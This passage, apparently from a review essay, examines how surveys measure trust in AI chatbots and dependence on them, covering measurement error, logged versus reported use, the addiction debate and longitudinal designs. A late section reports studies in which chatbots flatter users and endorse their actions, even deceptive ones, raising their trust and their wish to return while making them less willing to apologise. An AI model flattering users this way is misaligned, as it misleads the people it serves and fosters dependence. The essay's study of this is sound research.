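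In the British survey, alpha was 0.69 for acceptance of AI and 0.84 for instrumental dependence. If the observed correlation between them were 0.40, the corrected value would be

0.40 / √(0.69 × 0.84) = 0.53

Acceptance would then share 28% of its variance with dependence, rather than 16%. Even if the two were perfectly correlated, the observed correlation could be no higher than 0.76.

Random error also distorts comparisons between predictors. The trust scale has eight items and an alpha of 0.91, so it is much less noisy than the two-item acceptance score. Suppose that the two matter equally. Each truly correlates at 0.53 with instrumental dependence, and they correlate at 0.60 with each other, which gives each a β of 0.33. Random error would reduce the correlations to 0.46 for trust and dependence, 0.40 for acceptance and dependence, and 0.47 for trust and acceptance. A researcher would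 then calculate

β for trust = (0.46 − 0.40 × 0.47) / (1 − 0.47²) = 0.35

β for acceptance = (0.40 − 0.46 × 0.47) / (1 − 0.47²) = 0.24

The converted British coefficients were 0.38 and 0.21. Trust may therefore have had a larger coefficient than acceptance largely because the researchers measured it with a longer questionnaire. For relationship dependence, acceptance had the larger coefficient despite its noisier score, so the true difference there is probably larger.

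The correction for unreliability accounts only for random error. If 0.10 of an observed correlation of 0.40 comes from agreement bias, the true correlation is 0.30 / 0.76 = 0.39, but the formula still gives 0.53. Agreement bias also raises alpha by making answers more consistent, so a biased scale can look reliable. A corrected correlation is therefore not necessarily closer to the truth than the original.

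### Reported use and logged use

Most surveys also rely on people's own estimates of their chatbot use. The British respondents rated their frequency of use from 0 ("very infrequently") to 10 ("very frequently"), but the scale didn't define these numbers in hours or days. The hesitant user, who spends twenty minutes a day with a chatbot, might choose 9 because none of their friends use one, while the programmer might choose 7 because colleagues use one even more.

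People misjudge how much they use other media. A study of TikTok, *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025), cites research in which Facebook users overestimated the time they spent on the site but underestimated how often they visited it. TikTok users also tended to overestimate their time on the app.

In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared people's reports of their chatbot use with records of their messages, though they looked at kinds of use, not hours. They asked 52 people what they used AI for, then had a language model classify 140,834 messages these people had sent since December 2022. They wanted to know how often users asked AI to judge or decide a personal question for them and how often they asked for help working it out.

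Only 12 of the 52 participants correctly named their most frequent kind of use. The records showed that they most often asked AI to make a decision, which they ranked third. They ranked asking for help with deliberation second, but it was second to last in the records. One participant had known that they relied on AI a lot, "but not 66% of the time". Some of the mismatch may arise because participants understood the categories differently from how the model applied them, although 92% agreed afterwards that the analysis described their use accurately.

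Scores for instrumental dependence on the LLM-D12 may be too low, because several items are about turning to a model for decisions, and many users apparently do so more often than they realise. Self-reports still have some value, since the records show that participants who said they asked AI for advice every day did make more requests for judgements and decisions.

Random mistakes in reported use would weaken its correlation with attitudes, but mistakes that depend on attitudes could create a correlation. Suppose reported use correlates at 0.5 with logged use, so that other influences account for 75% of the variance in reported use. If those influences correlated at 0.4 with acceptance of AI, perhaps because enthusiasts like to think of themselves as heavy users, reported use would correlate with acceptance at √0.75 × 0.4 = 0.35, even if enthusiasts used chatbots no more than anyone else.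 This could explain part of the 0.57 correlation between liking ChatGPT and using it often in the first survey by de Winter and colleagues.

Logs are also incomplete. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) used browsing records that cover only websites visited on home computers, so it probably underestimates total use. A log of one service misses use of other services. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), 312 of the 408 people eligible to donate their ChatGPT records also used another AI service more than once a month.

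People who agree to share their logs may also differ from those who refuse. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a survey of users of the companion service Character.AI, found that the 237 people who donated their chat histories were more often single, had used chatbots for longer and disclosed more about themselves. The paper is inconsistent on whether they were also heavier users. In the 2026 study, ChatGPT users who donated their records reported about the same frequency of use as those who did not. But all of them were established users, so the comparison cannot show whether occasional users would be equally willing to donate.

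Combining questionnaires with conversation logs avoids some of these problems. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) linked people's survey answers to their conversations, because answers may reflect how people see themselves more than what they do. This method also guards against common-method bias. Cheng and colleagues found that people who saw AI as warmer asked it for more judgements and decisions. Since the researchers counted those requests in conversation records, a habit of agreeing with survey statements cannot explain the link. But logs do not record whether a person feels uneasy without a chatbot, so research on dependence will still need questionnaires or interviews.

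### The dispute over "ChatGPT addiction"

Even an accurate score leaves open what a high score means. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, argue against calling intensive or habitual chatbot use an addiction. They point out that new technologies have repeatedly set off moral panics, and that researchers have modelled at least four ChatGPT addiction scales on the criteria for substance use disorders. The core of their argument has three steps:

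1. To call a behaviour addictive, researchers need convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and functional impairment.
2. Research on chatbot use has not provided such evidence.
3. Researchers should therefore not call it addictive, since the label could lead to needless treatment and excessive regulation of useful tools.

The scales alone cannot provide the missing evidence, because they are scored on the assumption that certain experiences are symptoms of addiction. A student who misses the chatbot during an outage scores points for "withdrawal", but an office worker who misses a spreadsheet might too. *Addictive use of social media scales are not necessarily measuring problematic behavior* (2026) raises a similar objection to social media scales that use the same criteria and combine them into one total.

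Answers about loss of control are also hard to interpret. In the Zimbabwean survey that Vasiliu describes, 65.8% of the undergraduates reported failed attempts to cut down on AI, twice the share who showed addictive patterns of use. A failed attempt may mean that a student has lost control, or only that they planned to write an essay without AI and then used it anyway.

Several researchers have replied that some people do suffer harm. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed 334 entries from 14 Reddit forums in which users described their own addictive use, including conflict with other parts of their lives and relapses after trying to stop. The researchers distinguish three types of addiction, centred on role-play, companionship and the endless pursuit of information. They accept that everyday behaviour should not be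 treated as an illness, but argue that leaving real problems undiagnosed also harms people.

These accounts are good evidence that some people feel unable to control their use. They don't show how common this is, because the researchers searched for posts with words such as "addiction" and "hooked". They also kept only posts that fitted existing definitions of behavioural addiction, so we would expect the symptoms to match those definitions.

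Vasiliu describes a clinical case that comes closer to what the critics ask for. A 50-year-old man with a history of depression spent about two hours a day with five virtual lovers he had created in ChatGPT, and his sleep and work suffered. With his psychiatrist's agreement, he replaced them with two sisterly characters and excluded romantic themes, and he improved over the next ten days. The man was impaired and distressed, but his depression may have led to the chatbot use. Vasiliu notes that psychiatrists often struggle to tell whether problematic internet use is a separate disorder or a consequence of another one.

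*Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?*, a study of undergraduates, cites weaker evidence that the technology could be addictive. In a Colombian experiment, young adults valued generative AI tools more than money under certain conditions. Danish pupils who used chatbots for friendly conversation were lonelier than those who did not. But people also pay for tools that do them no harm, and lonely pupils may have more reason to talk to a chatbot.

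*Chatbot Addiction and Its Impact on Psychiatric Diagnosis* (2025), a psychiatrist's commentary in Psychiatric Times, takes a position between the two. The psychiatrist believes that chatbots sometimes lead to harmful compulsive use, especially among young and vulnerable people, but considers it "far too early" for new diagnoses. The psychiatrist still advises colleagues to ask about chatbots when a patient develops new symptoms or old ones get worse.

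Researchers can also defend dependence measures without claiming that anyone is addicted. Yankouskaya and colleagues think that applying clinical criteria could label sensible behaviour a disorder, and they do not treat a high LLM-D12 score as a sign of dysfunction. This answers the critics' main objection, but the team weakens the defence by defining instrumental dependence as a form of "overreliance", although none of the six items that measure it covers whether the model's answers were right or whether the task justified using it.

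Dagnino and colleagues agree with the critics that a scale should not count efficient delegation as a problem. They also think that addiction criteria are incomplete here. Unlike gambling machines, chatbots simulate empathy, so questions about tolerance and withdrawal may miss a person who has come to prefer a chatbot's company to other people's. They would place use on a continuum that includes beneficial reliance, and consider use problematic only if it leads to impairment, loss of control or distress.

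Clinicians could test the scales against this standard by interviewing high and low scorers without knowing their scores. The interviews should easily distinguish the programmer from the hesitant user, even though their instrumental dependence scores differ by only one point.

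## Whether attitudes lead to heavy use or follow from it

Even a perfect questionnaire, given only once, could not show whether people's attitudes to AI came before their heavy use.

### Three explanations of one correlation

*Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) reports a survey of 934 people in which those who trusted generative AI more also used it more often (β = 0.308), with age, gender, education, employment, residence and years of internet use held constant. The obvious explanation is that trust leads to use.

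Use may instead build trust. Half of the 24 participants in *Generative Confidants* (2026), a study of people who turn to AI for emotional support, recalled their earlier views of it. Some had seen no point in telling a robot about their feelings. Others had assumed that AI was here to stay and had set out to practise with it. One participant wrote of "a kind of trust I've built with AI over time". These accounts rely on memory, and such a study is unlikely to include people who tried a chatbot and gave up on it. Research on algorithms nevertheless commonly distinguishes initial trust from trust that comes from experience, as *Generative AI use and self-perceived employability among young adults in China* notes.

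A third factor could also produce both trust and heavy use. People who are younger or good with technology may trust chatbots more and use them more. A lonely person may open a chatbot for company and also want to believe what it writes. The Chinese survey controlled for age and years online, so these probably do not explain the whole link. It did not control for distress or AI literacy, although literacy was much more closely tied to trust (β = 0.690) than use was.

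The size of a correlation between an attitude and chatbot use does not show which causes the other. Suppose that trust and use correlate at 0.31. Each extra standard deviation of trust might add 0.31 standard deviations of use, or the reverse might be true. A third factor that produces both would also explain the correlation if it correlated at only 0.56 with each, because 0.56 × 0.56 is about 0.31. The direction matters in practice, because a university that taught its students to doubt chatbots would reduce their use only if trust leads to use.

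Statistical models with several steps do not show whether attitudes lead to heavy use or follow from it when the data come from one survey. *Perceived AI empowerment and threat in relation to university students' dependence* treats trust as a step between students' opinions of AI and their dependence on it, but the researchers acknowledge that their design cannot establish which came first.

The direction of cause is also unclear for AI anxiety. If anxious people use chatbots less, anxiety may lead them to avoid chatbots, or people who use chatbots may have found them less frightening than they expected. Confidence with computers could both lower anxiety and increase use.

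### The cross-lagged design

Researchers can learn more by measuring the same people twice. In a cross-lagged design, they measure both variables on both occasions and predict each later score from both earlier ones. With every score in standard deviations, the equations for trust and use are

use₂ = a₁ × use₁ + b₁ × trust₁ + error

trust₂ = a₂ × trust₁ + b₂ × use₁ + error

The coefficients a₁ and a₂ show how stable each variable is. The cross-lagged coefficients, b₁ and b₂, show whether each variable predicts later differences in the other. If b₁ is positive, then of two people who used chatbots equally at first, the one who trusted them more tended to use them more later.

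Suppose that trust and use correlate at 0.30 in the first survey, that early use correlates at 0.60 with later use, and that early trust correlates at 0.30 with later use. (These numbers are invented.) Then

b₁ = (0.30 − 0.30 × 0.60) / (1 − 0.30²) = 0.13

Early trust seemed to predict later chatbot use quite well, but more than half of that link arose because people who trusted chatbots more were already using them more.

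The design helps establish the order of events, since later use cannot have caused earlier trust. A clearly positive b₁ and a b₂ near zero would be evidence that trust leads to use and not the reverse. If both are positive, trust and use may reinforce each other.

A lasting third factor can mislead researchers, however. Imagine that people differ in their enthusiasm for technology, that each of the four scores correlates at 0.70 with enthusiasm, and that nothing else connects them. Every pair of scores then correlates at 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49, and

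b₁ = (0.49 − 0.49 × 0.49) / (1 − 0.49²) = 0.33

The other coefficient, b₂, is also 0.33. A researcher would conclude that trust and use reinforce each other, although neither affects the other. The error arises because a single use score measures a person's enthusiasm imperfectly, and the trust score supplies some of the missing information.

Du and Yu (2026), in *Does low confidence drive reliance on AI, or does reliance erode confidence?*, describe the random-intercept model, which separates each person's usual levels of confidence and reliance from temporary changes. The model requires at least three surveys of the same people. Du and Yu applied it to four surveys of students of Chinese language and literature over one academic year. Researchers can use it to test whether a student who relied on AI more than usual in one survey was less confident than usual in the next. Lasting enthusiasm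 doesn't distort this comparison, because it is part of the student's usual level. But something temporary, such as a term full of difficult essays, could still affect both confidence and reliance.

The interval between surveys also matters. If a bad answer lowers someone's trust for a week, two surveys six months apart will probably miss it.

### Distress and later dependence among adolescents

*AI Technology panic* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2024) used the cross-lagged design with 3,843 Chinese adolescents, aged 13 on average, surveyed in the spring and autumn of 2022. Five items measured dependence, including "I feel anxious and upset when I cannot use artificial intelligence". The adolescents also completed standard questionnaires on depression and general anxiety. The 17% rate of dependence that Vasiliu cites comes from the spring survey, and by the autumn the rate had risen to 24%.

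The researchers wanted to know whether mental health problems predict later dependence or dependence predicts later problems:

| Spring score | Autumn score | β | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | AI dependence | 0.104 | < 0.001 |
| AI dependence | Depression | 0.018 | 0.188 |
| General anxiety | AI dependence | 0.078 | < 0.001 |
| AI dependence | General anxiety | 0.018 | 0.191 |

Distress predicted later dependence, but dependence did not predict later distress. The second result is informative because the sample was large enough to narrow the plausible range for the link between dependence and later depression to about −0.01 to 0.04. The link from depression to later dependence is also modest. Of two pupils who were equally dependent in the spring, one who was a standard deviation more depressed at that time would score about 0.07 points higher on the 1-to-4 dependence scale in the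 autumn.

With only two surveys, Huang and colleagues could not separate lasting differences between pupils from changes within each pupil. Trouble at home, for example, might make a pupil both depressed and more inclined to turn to AI. But a lasting third factor would usually produce links in both directions, as in the enthusiasm example, so finding a link in only one direction is some evidence against one.

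The pupils' reasons for using AI are more relevant to acceptance. Those who used it to escape problems or avoid being alone were more dependent later (β between 0.107 and 0.118), but those who used it to find information were not (β = −0.010 and −0.012 in the two models). Using AI for information is the closest thing in the study to finding it useful, which correlates with dependence at about 0.3 in several surveys of university students. Believing that AI is useful may go with dependence without preceding it. Information may also have mattered less to 13-year-olds than to students with essays to write.

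The findings may not apply to current chatbots. Huang and colleagues asked about AI in general, including social robots and voice assistants such as Siri. The definition printed in the paper mentions ChatGPT, but ChatGPT came out only at the end of 2022, so almost all the pupils must have had older systems in mind.

The study also did not measure AI anxiety, acceptance of AI, perceived trustworthiness or need for cognition. Its anxiety questionnaire asks only about worry in general. The study therefore supports only half of the explanation that distress produces both trust and use. It found that distress came before dependence, but did not test whether distress also came before trust.

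A later study, *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students*, surveyed students three times. Those who were more dependent on AI were less inclined to avoid unpleasant thoughts and feelings, and through this they tended to have fewer anxiety symptoms. The researchers warn against concluding that dependence protects people. Their scale covers reassurance from AI, fear of replacement and competitive pressure, so high scorers may simply be students who are more involved in their work. For adolescents, the review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes the longitudinal evidence as "especially limited".

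### Trust and attitudes over time

A few panel studies, which survey the same people repeatedly, suggest that trust in AI and attitudes toward it change with use, though not always for the better. In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025), students reported how their trust had changed after first using a programming assistant and again after using it for longer. Trust was more likely to rise after first use and to fall after extended use (p = 0.03).

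Different parts of trust can also move in opposite directions. Over the three surveys in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), participants came to see AI as more reliable, but their ratings of its data safety fell from 5.5 to 4.9 between the second survey and the third. A single trust score that combined the two could have shown no change.

*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed attitudes and dependence together in 114 people for more than a year. Their self-assessed dependence rose, while their positive attitudes to AI fell from an average of 3.84 to 3.65 and their negative attitudes fell further, from 3.45 to 3.17. Evidently people can become more dependent on AI without coming to like it more. Because both kinds of attitude weakened, AI may simply have become ordinary to them, rather than exposure having calmed their fears.

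However, averages do not show whether a person's attitudes predict their dependence. The people whose approval fell least may have become the most dependent, in which case acceptance and dependence would still be positively linked even though average acceptance fell and average dependence rose.

The longest of these studies is by Zhang (2026), in *From “usefulness” to “dependence”*, who surveyed 524 Chinese students four times between June 2024 and December 2025. Average scores on a scale from 1 to 7 were:

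| Measure | June 2024 | December 2024 | June 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived usefulness | 5.24 | 4.12 | 4.14 | 4.65 |
| Trust | 4.38 | 3.96 | 3.92 | 4.49 |
| Technology concerns | 6.08 | 5.46 | 4.71 | 4.02 |
| Ethical concerns | 5.36 | 4.17 | 4.18 | 5.28 |

Technology concerns, which cover inaccurate answers and the safety of students' data, fell steadily. The exposure explanation predicts this pattern for AI anxiety, but doubting a chatbot's accuracy is different from being afraid of AI. Ethical concerns, such as bias and cheating, fell and then returned. The study had no comparison group of students who did not use AI, so the changes may have had little to do with use. Chatbots also improved over those 18 months, and Zhang notes that Chinese universities moved from prohibiting AI to encouraging it within two years.

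Students who trusted AI more in the first survey had a stronger intention to continue using it 18 months later (β = 0.400). But Zhang did not control for their intention in the first survey, even though the survey had measured it. Trusting students may already have been keener to continue. Trust and intention correlate at about 0.35 in Zhang's data. If early intention correlated at 0.45 with later intention (an invented figure), the adjusted coefficient would be

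β for early trust = (0.400 − 0.35 × 0.45) / (1 − 0.35²) = 0.28

This would still be a substantial link, but other features of the data cast doubt on it. All 524 students completed all four surveys, which is very unusual over 18 months. Students who trusted AI more were also more concerned about its accuracy and data safety (r = 0.354), the opposite of what one would expect. If some items were scored in the wrong direction, the apparent fall in concern could be a fall in confidence. Students who scored higher on AI habits, a measure that includes the item "I cannot do without AI anymore", reported less academic dependence (r = −0.374), which is just as puzzling. Four fifths of the students were women, and almost all studied humanities or social sciences. The study therefore adds little to the case that trust leads to continued use.

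### The MIT and OpenAI experiment

In all of these panel studies, people decided for themselves how to use AI. In a randomised experiment, chance assigns people to treatments, so the groups should not differ systematically in trust, distress or anything else at the start. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised experiment by researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot.

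The researchers randomly assigned each participant a way of communicating with the chatbot (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and a type of conversation (open-ended, non-personal or personal), making nine combinations. Participants had to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day, but they chose how much longer to spend on it. The researchers measured loneliness, contact with real people, problematic use and emotional dependence, which is similar to relationship dependence in the LLM-D12.

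A revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effect of the assigned conditions on any of the four outcomes. But with about 327 people for each way of communicating, the experiment could easily have missed differences of less than 0.2 standard deviations.

People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes whichever condition they were in. Because they chose their own hours, this result has the same three possible explanations as a survey correlation. Long conversations may make people lonely and dependent, lonely people may seek long conversations, or a difficult month may cause both. Since everyone used the chatbot, the experiment also cannot show whether five minutes a day made people more dependent than they would have been if they had not used it.

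People who trusted the chatbot more were more emotionally dependent on it at the end of the four weeks (β = 0.13). Fang and colleagues measured trust at the end too, so this doesn't show that trust led to dependence. People who had grown attached to the chatbot might have trusted it for that reason. The link is also weak, accounting for less than 2% of the variance on its own.

The researchers could have tested these explanations by also randomising how long people used the chatbot. If they had assigned half the participants to five minutes a day and half to forty, any difference in dependence would have come from the extra time. Measuring trust on the first day would have shown whether trust predicted dependence or grew alongside it.

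### Flattering chatbots and the wish to return

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) varied a chatbot's sycophancy, its tendency to agree with or flatter users too much, and measured how this affected people's trust in it. They first tested 11 language models and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone.

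Two randomised experiments followed. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes, such as a conflict with relatives, and read an AI reply saying they were either in the right or in the wrong. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified.

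The table shows how much higher people's ratings were when the chatbot sided with them:

| Rating | Imagined dispute | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | 9% | 9% |
| Trust in the chatbot's competence | 6% | 8% |
| Trust in its morality | 6% | 9% |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | 13% | 13% |

Participants who received flattering replies also felt more certain that they were right and were less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects did not differ significantly with people's attitudes to AI.

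Because people were randomly assigned to the replies they received, the rise in trust came from the chatbot's behaviour and not from differences between the people who used it. The experiments therefore support the idea that people's trust depends on their experience of using a chatbot. This trust need not reflect accuracy, because in the imagined disputes the replies that people trusted more contradicted the judgement of most human readers.

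The evidence that trust then leads to repeated use is weaker. Flattery raised both trust and the wish to return, so it could be causing both separately. In the second experiment, the likelihood of returning rose by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale, while the two kinds of trust rose by 0.43 and 0.45 points on a scale from 0 to 7. If flattery worked only through trust, each point of trust would have to add about 1.4 points (0.61 / 0.44) to the likelihood of returning. That seems too much for two scales of similar length. People probably also wanted to return for other reasons, such as the pleasure of hearing that they were right.

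Some of the difference may not be due to flattery. The comparison chatbot in the second experiment was instructed to treat people's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", and participants may have disliked being condemned more than they enjoyed being praised. A third group with an even-handed chatbot would have separated the two effects.

The researchers also measured only what people said they would do. Huang and colleagues cite research in which people who wanted entertainment from AI intended to keep using it but did not use it more later. A single conversation cannot show whether the extra trust would last. The programming students' trust often fell with longer use, but a bug in a program is easier to notice than bad advice about a quarrel. A chatbot that flatters people on every visit might keep their trust high.

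To test whether trust leads to heavy use, researchers would have to change people's trust, as Liu, Jiang and Pang did by labelling an answer as fabricated, and then count how often those people returned to the chatbot over the following weeks.
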